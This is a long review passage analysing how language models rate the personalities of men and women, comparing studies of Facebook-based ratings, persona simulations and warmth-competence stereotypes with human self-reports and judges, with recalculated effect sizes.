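Choi and colleagues suggest three reasons why American models might exceed local self-reports in other languages, but tested none of them. The models learn mostly from English text, which contains Western ideas about men and women. Developers also do most of their safety training in English, and its effects may not carry over to other languages. Or the models may apply associations from English to every language as if they were universal.

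The raw gaps give some hints. If safety training reduced stereotypes in English but didn't carry over to other languages, the gaps should be larger in those languages. For the American models as a group, the gap is larger only in Japanese (0.39 points, compared with 0.34 in English), and it is smallest in Korean (0.25). Claude's gap is the same in English and Korean, which fits the idea of universal associations better. GPT's gap doesn't fit that idea, because it shrinks by almost half in Korean, much as the gap between men's and women's self-reports does.

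Japanese prompts produced the largest raw gap in four of the six models, including DeepSeek, which was built in China. Japanese is the only one of the languages without an official observer form, so the researchers made their own by putting "he" or "she" into the self-report version. The questionnaire could therefore be partly responsible for the gap, and it would help to have a Japanese speaker check how naturally the new items read.

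Research on other gender stereotypes gives mixed evidence on how much language matters. *EuroGEST (2025)* tested 16 stereotypes in European languages and found mostly the same ones throughout. Three models linked women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with strength and leadership. One exception was weakness, which the models clearly linked with women in Slovenian, but with neither sex or with men in most other languages. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text (2026)* compared texts that GPT-5 mini wrote under male and female versions of a prompt. The differences ran in the same direction across languages. Their size varied, but was unrelated to gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages.

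The kind of task can matter as much as the language. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same questions to eight models. The answers of the five general-purpose models correlated with the local survey at 0.81 on average. But when the models wrote scripts and stories about someone doing these tasks, they made the person male far more often than their direct answers implied. This shift was statistically significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but in English prompts about people from India, Kenya and Nigeria it was much smaller and could have been chance.

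Kazemi and colleagues could see this because they named the country in the prompt and varied the language separately. Candidate A has no stated nationality. A chatbot asked in Korean might treat the candidate as Korean and draw on what it has learned about Korean men and women, or its answer might not depend on where the company is. An English prompt about a Korean candidate and a Korean prompt about an American one would help distinguish these possibilities.

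## GPT-4 infers personality from people's Facebook posts

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 1,000 real people from their Facebook posts. These people had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, so we can compare each person's ratings with their self-report, which was impossible with Choi and colleagues' imaginary Candidate A. The models ranked men about as accurately as they ranked women. They rated women as far more agreeable than men, but the women described themselves as only slightly more agreeable.

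### Two hundred posts per person

The posts come from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. Its users took psychological tests and could donate their profiles to research. Peters and Matz randomly chose 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item IPIP questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. Their average age was 24, and 63.1% were women.

The prompt began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" and instructed the model to consider how personality might show in online posts and to reply with only a number from 1 to 5 for each trait. It did not mention the writer's gender. It also contained no questionnaire items, so the model had no guidance on what a 4 for agreeableness should mean.

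Because the models could read only a limited amount of text at once, the researchers submitted each person's latest 200 posts in ten batches of 20. Posts averaged 17 words, so a batch was about 340 words long. The researchers had the models rate every batch three times, and each person's score on a trait is the mean of the 30 ratings. The ratings were fairly consistent across the three rounds, though not necessarily accurate, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 to 0.94 for GPT-4, depending on the trait.

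### How well the ratings matched self-reports

The table gives the correlation between the models' ratings and people's self-reports.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 did better on every trait, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.31, someone GPT-4 rates above average on a trait has about a 60% chance of also scoring above average in their self-report, compared with 50% by chance. Peters and Matz note that models trained specifically to predict questionnaire scores from such posts do somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.37 in one study. Most of the correlations came close to their maximum well before the model had seen all 200 posts, and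 a single batch of 20 was quite informative.

The researchers also had ratings of 68 of the users by Facebook friends. These ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at 0.30 on average, almost the same as GPT-4's figure for the whole sample. Peters and Matz conclude that ChatGPT is about as accurate as human observers.

A sample of 68 people is too small to support that conclusion. If the correlation for a single trait is 0.30, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.50. The friends also answered only ten questions, two per trait. Observers in Allik and colleagues' much larger study answered 240 questions and typically reached correlations of about 0.4. GPT-4 may be as accurate as a friend who fills in a very short questionnaire, but it is probably less accurate than a friend who fills in a long one.

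GPT-4's ratings correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28 on average. For conscientiousness, the models and the friends agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the users' self-ratings. Peters and Matz take this agreement as a sign that ChatGPT relies on similar cues to human judges, but they later say they can't tell which cues it uses. The second statement is safer, because two judges can reach similar ratings from different evidence, and the friends knew these people outside Facebook.

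### Have newer models become more accurate?

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are now very old. Later studies have used newer models, but their results vary too much with the text and method to show steady progress.

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had GPT-4o estimate personality from essays by 2,347 psychology students and tweets by 294 people. The students had spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came into their heads. The best correlations between GPT-4o's estimates and self-reports were between 0.25 and 0.29, no higher than GPT-4's on Facebook posts. For openness on Twitter, the correlation was very low or negative.

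The researchers also had the model score its confidence in each rating. These confidence scores had little to do with accuracy. They were higher when the personality scores were higher, and they stayed fairly high when the researchers cut the number of tweets until the correlations approached zero. An employer therefore can't use them to tell which applicants have written enough for an accurate rating.

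Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models rate people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better, and the average of all seven models matched them best. Averaging probably helps because the models make partly different mistakes.

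GPT-5 mini did far worse on transcripts of interviews with 518 adults. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) found correlations with self-reports between −0.09 and 0.16, and asking the model to reason before answering made almost no difference. They suggest that people may reveal less when answering an interviewer's questions than in the freer speech of Wright and colleagues' samples. This can't be the whole explanation, since the students in Piastra and Catellani's study also wrote freely.

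Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini by training it further on interviews paired with the speakers' own scores. On interviews held back for testing, the correlation between the model's scores and the speakers' own reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but stayed slightly below zero for openness. The two high correlations may be somewhat misleading, because the interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and college students, and each group answered different questions. If the groups also differed in their average scores, the model could have done well partly by recognising which group a speaker belonged to. A fine-tuned model could also learn to predict scores partly from a speaker's gender.

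Personality is presumably easier to judge from people's descriptions of themselves than from status updates. Sophie Körner and her colleagues in Mainz had 70 people write in German about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten human raters and six chatbots then rated the writers. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), both the humans and the chatbots could infer personality traits from these texts, but the chatbots tended to rate the writers higher on openness and self-esteem.

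SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inferred people's traits less accurately from their writing after a language model had edited it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to assess applicants from cover letters, many of which a chatbot has probably edited.

None of these newer studies reports how accuracy or average ratings differed between men and women. Zhu and colleagues studied 260 men and 257 women but did not compare the two groups. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* lists gender among the differences that Wright and colleagues did not test. The best evidence on gender therefore still comes from the two models from 2023.

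### Women's and men's average ratings

Peters and Matz report the gender gaps as t statistics, which measure how clearly a gap stands out from chance and so grow with the size of the sample. We can convert them to Cohen's d using the numbers of women (631) and men (369):

d = t × √(1/631 + 1/369) = t × 0.0655

The table gives the results of this calculation. A positive number means that women scored higher. A dash marks a gap that was not statistically significant, which in this sample means one smaller than about 0.13 in either direction.

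| Trait | Self-reports | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | – | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | – | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | – | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | – | – |

The self-reported gap in neuroticism (t = 6.53) is about the usual size, but the gap in agreeableness (t = 2.31) is less than half the size found in large surveys. People who installed a personality app and posted at least 200 times may not be typical. Even so, the agreeableness gap in GPT-4's ratings (0.89, t = 13.63) is about twice the largest human figure in Löckenhoff and colleagues' comparison of self-reports, observer reports and beliefs.

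These values of d are easier to interpret than Choi and colleagues', because the gaps are divided by the variation between 1,000 people rather than between repeated runs. They can still exaggerate a gap if a model's ratings vary less from person to person than self-reports do. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's agreeableness ratings was 64% to 78% of that of self-reports, depending on the prompt. If the same were true of the Facebook ratings, the gap of 0.89 would shrink to between 0.57 and 0.69 standard deviations of the self-reports, which is still about four times the self-reported gap.

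If someone used GPT-4's ratings to rank equal numbers of men and women by agreeableness, women would make up about 84% of the top tenth, given the gap of 0.89. With the self-reported gap of 0.15, they would make up about 57%. Both figures assume that men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

### Why the errors were larger for men

Peters and Matz also measured the models' errors, meaning the absolute difference between a model's rating and the person's self-report. Both models had larger errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and GPT-3.5 also had larger errors for men on openness. Only GPT-4's extraversion ratings had larger errors for women. The researchers conclude that the models' inferences are less accurate for men.

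But within each gender, the ratings correlated with self-reports about equally well. Both results can hold because a general tendency to rate people too high or too low affects the errors but not the correlations. Suppose women's self-reports of agreeableness average 3.6 and men's 3.5, while a model's ratings average 3.2 for women and 2.8 for men. The ratings are too low by 0.4 for women and 0.7 for men, so the model looks less accurate for men. Adding one point to every rating would make them too high by 0.6 for women and 0.3 for men. The model would then look less accurate for women, although the correlations would be the same.

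The Facebook results fit this explanation on every trait. Both models rated people too low on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and rated men lower than women, so men's ratings were further from their self-reports. GPT-4 rated people too high on extraversion, and rated women higher than men, so its errors were larger for women. Both models also rated people too high on neuroticism, but women had described themselves as more neurotic, so the same high rating was closer to their self-reports.

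Which gender gets the larger errors may therefore change with the text. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 read short letters by 155 Czechs and rated the writers as more extraverted than they rated themselves, and about as agreeable. On Facebook posts it had rated people too low on both traits. If it also rated Czech women as more extraverted than Czech men, the errors on that trait would tend to be larger for women. (The Czech study doesn't compare the ratings of its 77 men and 78 women.)

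The equal correlations also count against Peters and Matz's suggestion that women may reveal their personalities more accurately online. If they did, the models should have ranked women more accurately than men. But with 631 women and 369 men, the test could easily miss a difference of 0.1, such as a correlation of 0.35 for women and 0.25 for men. Still, the larger errors for men are not evidence that personality is harder to infer from men's posts.

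Even a large gender gap in the models' ratings has little effect on their overall correlations with self-reports. Peters and Matz removed the gap by standardising the ratings separately for men and women, and the correlations did not change significantly. For agreeableness, we calculate that GPT-4's overall correlation of 0.32 would still be 0.32 without the gaps of 0.89 and 0.15 between women and men.

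### Stereotypes, writing styles and hidden traits

The simplest explanation for a missing gender gap in a model's ratings is that the model can't infer the trait very well from posts. Someone who worries a great deal, for example, may post little about it. If GPT-4's ratings differed between men and women only because the trait itself did, we would expect the gap in its ratings to be the self-reported gap multiplied by the correlation between ratings and self-reports. For neuroticism, this gives 0.43 × 0.29 = 0.12, which is just too small to be significant in a sample of this size. The models' failure to rate women as more neurotic therefore needs no special explanation.

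For agreeableness, the same calculation gives an expected gap of 0.15 × 0.32 = 0.05, but the actual gap was 0.89. Correcting for measurement error in the self-reports would raise the expected gap somewhat, but nowhere near that far. Poor visibility shrinks gaps, so it can't explain one this large, or why GPT-4 rated women higher on extraversion and conscientiousness when their self-reports didn't differ significantly from men's.

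The model may be applying a stereotype about women. The prompt didn't give the writer's gender, but 200 posts often reveal it, for example when a woman mentions her husband. The model may then rate her as warmer than a man who wrote the same words. The stereotype would have to be flattering, because the models rated women higher on all four desirable traits and no higher on neuroticism. People's beliefs about women are less flattering, since they include somewhat higher neuroticism.

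Men and women may also write differently on Facebook. Peters and Matz cite earlier research that found gender differences in how people present themselves online. If women thank and congratulate their friends more often than men with the same self-reported agreeableness do, a model using only the words would rate the women as more agreeable. Cheerful posts could also raise their ratings for extraversion and hide signs of neuroticism. This would produce nearly the same pattern as a flattering stereotype, so we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

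If differences in writing are responsible, the model might not be rating anyone differently because of their gender, but its ratings would still be misleading. They would treat a style of posting as a trait, and this error would favour women. A human reader with only the posts might make the same error.

### Changing the writer's gender

A researcher could separate the two explanations by having a model rate the same posts twice, once with the writer described as a woman and once as a man. Any difference between the two ratings would come from the label. If men's and women's posts still got different ratings under the same label, that difference would come from the words. The researcher would also have to edit phrases such as "my husband", which could reveal the writer's gender or contradict the label.

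Peters and Matz's data would allow an easier test, because they include ten batches of posts for each person. If the model relies on a stereotype, the gap should be larger in batches that reveal the writer's gender than in batches that don't. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because posts that mention a husband or girlfriend also tend to cover different topics from other posts.

The closest experiment so far measures blame rather than the Big Five. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's gender and the other person's. Four models then judged whether the writer was to blame.

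Making the writer a woman lowered the odds of blame in all four models, by 9% in Qwen-32B, 26% in a DeepSeek model, 35% in GPT-5 mini and 52% in Llama-3.1-70B. These percentages make the effect seem larger than it was. In Llama, changing the writer's gender altered only about 4% of the verdicts, and some of those changes were random, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. But random changes should favour men and women equally often, and across the comparisons 52% to 64% of the changes favoured women.

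The gender of the other person mattered much more. Making that person a woman multiplied the odds of blaming the writer by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, the writer refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. All four models sided with a male writer when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

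This suggests another possible source of the gap in agreeableness. Most people who write about their partners are writing about someone of the other gender. If a model rates the same unkindness more harshly when its target is a woman, men will get lower agreeableness scores even if the writer's own gender doesn't directly affect the ratings. To check this, the labelling experiment would also need to vary the gender of the people mentioned in the posts.

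The model may not rate agreeableness the way it assigns blame, though. A verdict concerns one act in a dispute, and a writer who asks for a verdict is inviting the model to take sides. The rewriting was also imperfect, since only 92% of the posts in a check of 50 showed the intended gender of the writer.

Another experiment is weaker evidence against these results than it appears. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate how likable six fictional employees were from 1 to 7, then swapped the employees' names and pronouns. Dominic Reyes, for example, became Dominique Reyes. The average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones, and the researchers report no effect of gender.

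But the original and swapped sets were both balanced between men and women. If the models had rated every woman half a point higher than an identical man, both averages would have risen by a quarter of a point, and the difference between them would still have been zero. A valid test would compare all the male versions with all the female ones.

In one test without this problem, Mahmud and colleagues described the same employee, Alex Wilson, as "he", "she" or "they" and found no significant difference in likability. The profiles in this study describe how a person treats others and handles conflict, which leaves less room for a stereotype to affect the ratings than a few hundred words of status updates would.

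## Models told to answer as a man or a woman

GPT-4 rated each Facebook user from 200 posts. A persona prompt gives the model only a description of the person it must answer as. A researcher can repeat this with hundreds or thousands of descriptions to get something like an ordinary survey, then compare the results with real respondents' answers. Companies already sell panels of such "synthetic respondents", as Wang, Shan and Ku note in *Necessary for What?* (2026).

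Answering as a woman is a different task from rating a woman, which the chatbots tested by Choi and colleagues did. In both tasks, the model has to infer the answers from the description. If changing "woman" to "man" changes the answers, the difference must come from what the model associates with the two words.

The wording could still matter. A model might avoid rating women as nervous but agree with "I get nervous easily" when told to answer as a woman.

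### Two thousand invented people

In early 2024, de Winter, Driessen and Dodou had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people for *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (2024), each with an age, a gender, a job and three short descriptive phrases. One was a 24-year-old female graphic designer who always has her sketchbook at hand. The researchers then had a later version of GPT-4 complete the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with two items per trait, ten times for each person. They prompted it to imagine the person and "Rate this person / complete the questionnaire for this person", so the task fell between answering as the person and rating them.

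The average answers to the ten items correlated at 0.93 with those from a human study. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because most people say that they do a thorough job and deny being lazy, and a model can reproduce that pattern without reproducing the differences between people.

De Winter and colleagues report the gender differences as correlations (r). Half of the invented people were women, so we can convert the correlations to Cohen's d with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²). The table compares the results with the self-reports that Costa and colleagues compiled. Positive numbers mean women scored higher.

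| Trait | GPT-4's invented people | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Openness | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The gap in neuroticism almost disappears, as it did in GPT-4's ratings of Facebook users. De Winter and colleagues noticed this and compared their correlation of −0.04 with a figure of −0.40 from an earlier survey. That −0.40 is almost certainly a Cohen's d, because a correlation of that size would mean a d of 0.87, about twice what large surveys find. Their own correlation converts to a d of 0.08, which is still much smaller than 0.40.

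The descriptions may partly explain this result, since the published examples are mostly about talents and hobbies, which give the model little reason to rate anyone as anxious. The largest gender gap was on a separate psychopathy scale, with men scoring 0.61 higher than women.

GPT-4 also chose the jobs and hobbies. The published examples include a female yoga instructor, a woman with a lifestyle blog and a male software engineer who loves puzzles. If GPT-4 tends to give women and men different jobs and hobbies, the gaps between their scores partly reflect those choices. We can't tell from this experiment whether the graphic designer would have received different scores as a man.

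### Americans and Koreans

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2023), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, varied nationality instead. They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play "an adult from the United States" or from South Korea and to complete a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in English or Korean. They ran each combination of model, nationality and language 1,000 times, for a total of 8,000 completed questionnaires. The prompts didn't mention gender, which the researchers suggest testing next. The study is useful here because it gives raw scores for both real and simulated people.

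When GPT-4 played Americans in English and Koreans in Korean, all five differences between the two groups were in the same direction as in people. The table shows these differences in points on a scale from 2 to 14, and positive numbers mean that Americans scored higher.

| Trait | People, in points | GPT-4, in points | People, d | GPT-4, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
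| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4's difference between men and women was roughly twice the national one in the first three traits, measured by Cohen's d. In points, its difference was almost exactly right for extraversion and too small for the other four traits. The results differ because Cohen's d divides the difference by the spread of answers, and GPT-4's answers varied far less than people's. Choi and colleagues' run-to-run spread has the same problem.

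De Winter and colleagues' figures come from 2,000 different descriptions, so their spread is more meaningful, but it is also narrow. As a rough check, we can divide their gaps by the spread of the Americans' scores in this study, rescaled to the shorter range of the BFI-10. This reduces the agreeableness gap from 0.45 to about 0.15 and the conscientiousness gap from 0.43 to about 0.11. The apparent match on agreeableness was probably a coincidence, and the exaggeration on conscientiousness may not be real.

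Much of the difference between the two nationalities GPT-4 played also came from the language of the questionnaire. When it played both in English, the gap in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 point to 0.14. When it played both in Korean, the gap in agreeableness slightly reversed.

### Guessing gender from personality

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) started from personality instead of gender. They gave five models 826 personality questionnaires, filled in by GPT-4o rather than by real people, and had them invent a person to fit each one, including the person's gender. The researchers then changed the answers to give every questionnaire the highest possible neuroticism score, left the other traits alone, and repeated the test.

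The last column below shows how many times higher the odds of inventing a woman rather than a man were after the change.

| Model | Women, original answers | Women, maximum neuroticism | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 98.3% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 29.5% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 30.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 90.9% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | – |

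Some increase is reasonable, since women report more neuroticism than men. Suppose women average 0.4 standard deviations above men and both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Raising a score by k standard deviations then multiplies the odds that the person is a woman by e^(0.4k). The change to the questionnaires probably amounts to one or two standard deviations, which gives a factor between 1.5 and 2.2. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B are within this range. The increase for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far larger, leaving only two or three men among the 826 people.

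The models differ even more in their default gender than in their reactions. Given the same answers, GPT-3.5 invented a population that was 91% women, while Llama 3.2 3B invented only men. A model's default can therefore affect the genders it assigns more than anything it infers from personality.

Amidei and colleagues also maximised psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being non-binary in people, and warn that the models may be treating a minority as disordered.

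The models may instead have treated the answers as signs of an unconventional person. When the same two models answered a Big Five questionnaire while playing the original invented people, psychoticism correlated with openness at 0.71 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in Claude, and hardly at all with low agreeableness. If so, the association would be less hostile but still a stereotype.

### Changing one line of a profile

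The persona studies above measured personality in models from 2024 or earlier. The remaining 2026 audits include newer models, but they measure attitudes and experiences, so we can't compare their results with Big Five self-reports.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) avoided the problem of invented biographies by using data from 263 real Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their own performance. The researchers gave 37 models profiles of 100 of these employees, with facts such as age, gender, education and whether the person was a manager, and had the models answer the same questions. They then changed only one fact in each profile and ran the questionnaire again.

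| Fact changed | Average shift in models' answers | Average difference between real employees |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | none detected |

Both columns are in standard deviations of the employees' scores, so they are comparable. On average, the models reproduced the difference between managers and other staff at about its real size. The education figure is less certain, because only 15 employees had stopped at secondary school. The models also added a small gender difference that the employees' answers don't support. Its direction matched that of the employees' slight differences half the time, as often as guessing would.

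The survey could have missed a small real gender gap, since only 24% of the employees were men and it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 or more. The result shows that the models reacted little to gender, but not whether that was justified.

This also doesn't show that gender would have little effect on the models' answers to a personality test. The profiles contained much other information, whereas Choi and colleagues' chatbots were given only the candidate's sex. People probably also have weaker stereotypes about whether women are engaged at work than about whether they cry easily.

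Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also calculated a paired Cohen's d, which divides the average shift by how much the shift varies between profiles. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paired d for gender was 0.40, although the shift was only 0.10 human standard deviations. A tiny shift produces a large paired d when it is nearly the same for every profile, so they recommend reporting the shift in human standard deviations.

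### How a few cues can exaggerate a difference

People with the same gender, age and job still answer questions differently, for reasons that no profile lists. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of this variation models leave out. They described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, using 31 facts about each person, including gender, country, health and 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and life satisfaction.

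The facts predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5 mini's. The models' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated. Gemini's answers had 5.0 effective dimensions and GPT-5 mini's had 5.3, compared with 9.7 for people's. This number would be 15 if the answers to the 15 questions were unrelated, and 1 if they all rose and fell together.

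To calculate it, the researchers take the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the questions, square their sum and divide by the sum of their squares. For two unrelated questions, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, which gives 4 / 2 = 2 dimensions. If the two questions correlate at 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, which gives 4 / 3.28, or about 1.2 dimensions.

A model that relies too heavily on a few cues can distort a gender gap without changing the overall average. Suppose women average 3.7 and men 3.5 on a five-point agreeableness scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. Gender then explains less than 3% of the variation in agreeableness between people.

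A model that knows only someone's gender can't reproduce the other 97% of the variation. If it triples the actual difference between women and men, it will rate women 3.9 and men 3.3, which is 0.2 too high for women and 0.2 too low for men. In a sample with equal numbers of each, these errors cancel out in the average.

| | Women | Men | Overall average | Gap | Spread | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
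| People | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Model with too little spread | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model that also overweights gender | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

A researcher who checked only the overall average would approve both models. The first model's gap looks too large only because its answers vary too little, and dividing the gap by the human spread of 0.6 corrects this. The second model's gap really is three times too large, so d is still 1.0 after dividing by the human spread.

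Gemini's answers about life satisfaction show the same kind of exaggeration in real data. Its average was within 0.09 standard deviations of people's, but where the 31 facts predicted a one-point difference between two groups, Gemini's answers differed by about 1.55 points on average. These groups differ in many ways, and Suchecki and Florès don't report a separate result for gender.

Models don't always exaggerate differences. On interest in politics, a one-point difference between people shrank to 0.28 points in Gemini's answers and 0.21 in GPT-5 mini's, because both models answered "Quite interested" for nearly everyone.

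By the researchers' measure, the predictable part of the models' answers depended on the equivalent of seven or eight equally important facts, compared with six for people's answers. Some facts, especially values close in meaning to the question, mattered more in the models' answers than in people's. For example, how much someone cares about following rules accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5 mini's answers about teaching children obedience.

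A model that relies too heavily on one detail in a profile could exaggerate a gender gap even if it ignored gender. Suppose each profile records how much the person values helping others, and women value it slightly more than men do on average. If the model gives that detail too much weight when rating agreeableness, it will rate women too far above men. Changing only the word "woman" to "man" in a profile would not reveal the problem, because the rating would stay the same.

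Short profiles may have the opposite weakness, because a model given little besides gender might rely on gender more. The researchers didn't test profiles that short, but when they hid the most important fact from GPT-5 mini, the second most important usually took its place.

### Following the label

Wang and colleagues tested whether differences between simulated groups come from people's survey answers or from their demographic labels. They gave 14 models real Americans' answers to eight survey questions, along with their demographic profiles, and had the models predict each person's answers to other questions. In one condition, they shuffled the profiles, so one person's answers appeared with someone else's age, education and religion.

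With the shuffled profiles, the models' predictions differed more between the groups named in the prompts than between the groups people really belonged to, so the models were relying mainly on the label. Even so, when the profiles were correct, their predictions made groups look more alike than they are. The predictions preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but reduced or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups.

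Researchers often validate synthetic respondents by checking that they reproduce known differences between groups. Wang and colleagues' result shows why this is a weak test. A simulated panel could match the gender gap in agreeableness just by adding a little to every woman's score, without distinguishing more agreeable women from less agreeable ones.

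## Models compared with human judges instead of self-reports

Most of the human figures so far are self-reports, so a model's ratings could differ from them simply because the model is describing someone else. Comparing the model with human judges removes this problem. The judges are also describing someone else, so if they and the model answer the same question about the same target, any difference must have another cause.

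Human judges are also useful where no better benchmark exists. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* notes that researchers can compare a model's output about occupations with census data, but no census records character traits. However, judges' ratings only show what people believe, so a model that matched them perfectly would share their mistakes.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists who study how people judge others mostly use two dimensions, warmth and competence. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) defines warmth as covering friendliness, sincerity and helpfulness, and competence as covering intelligence, efficiency and skill. Both dimensions are central to the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. According to the theory, many stereotypes combine views of a group's warmth and competence, so one stereotype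 can both flatter and belittle a group.

Neither warmth nor competence is a Big Five trait. Warmth is close to agreeableness, since the usual words for it include "kind", "good-natured" and "trustworthy", though "friendly" belongs partly to extraversion. Competence overlaps with several traits. "Efficient" and "capable" fit conscientiousness, which has a facet called competence, but "intelligent" is closer to the intellect side of openness and "assertive" to extraversion. A model can therefore rate men as more competent and women as more conscientious without contradiction, if the first rating depends on words like "assertive" and the second on words like "tidy".

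### Seven groups as society sees them

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well words for warmth and competence describe women, men, gay men, lesbians, and bisexual, heterosexual and nonbinary people. The participants had to give society's view of each group, not their own. In August 2024 the researchers put similar questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B, generally running the rating prompt ten times for each word and group.

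People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all rated women highest on warmth and men highest on competence, with gay men, lesbians and bisexual people clustered in the middle. Gemini instead tended to give lower competence ratings to the groups it rated warmer. The models' rankings correlated strongly with people's on competence and moderately on warmth. But with only seven groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before we can confidently rule out chance, so the moderate correlation on warmth is weak evidence of agreement.

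The models' average ratings fell between 3 and 4, while people's fell between 2 and 4. Ostrow and Lopez correctly describe the models as more positive, but the narrower range also means the models placed the groups closer together, so they seem to have understated the stereotypes in scale points. The models may simply avoid harsh ratings. They generally refused to use negative words such as "cold", and Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in pilot tests, so the researchers turned the safety settings off.

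When people and models supplied their own words, they used more negative ones for nonbinary and bisexual people, including "confused" and "lost". This is better evidence of a stereotype than the low probabilities that older models gave to neopronouns, which may be low only because those words are rare.

The wording of the question limits what these results can show. A model that rates men as more competent "as viewed by society" may be describing a stereotype accurately without applying it to anyone. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* used an even more explicit instruction, telling ChatGPT to answer as most people in American society would. A model given a prompt like that is answering correctly if it gives the most common opinion every time.

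### Ratings, stories and images

Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) looked for stereotypes of warmth and competence in AI-generated ratings, stories and images. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that they found larger stereotypical differences between women and men in ChatGPT's output than in human-made content.

A larger difference between women and men means something different in ratings than in stories or images. On a rating scale, a model shows a larger difference than people do if it rates women half a point warmer than men and people rate them a quarter of a point warmer. A portrait usually has to show either a man or a woman, so a model that had learned only a slight association between warmth and women could still depict a woman nearly every time it was asked for a warm person.

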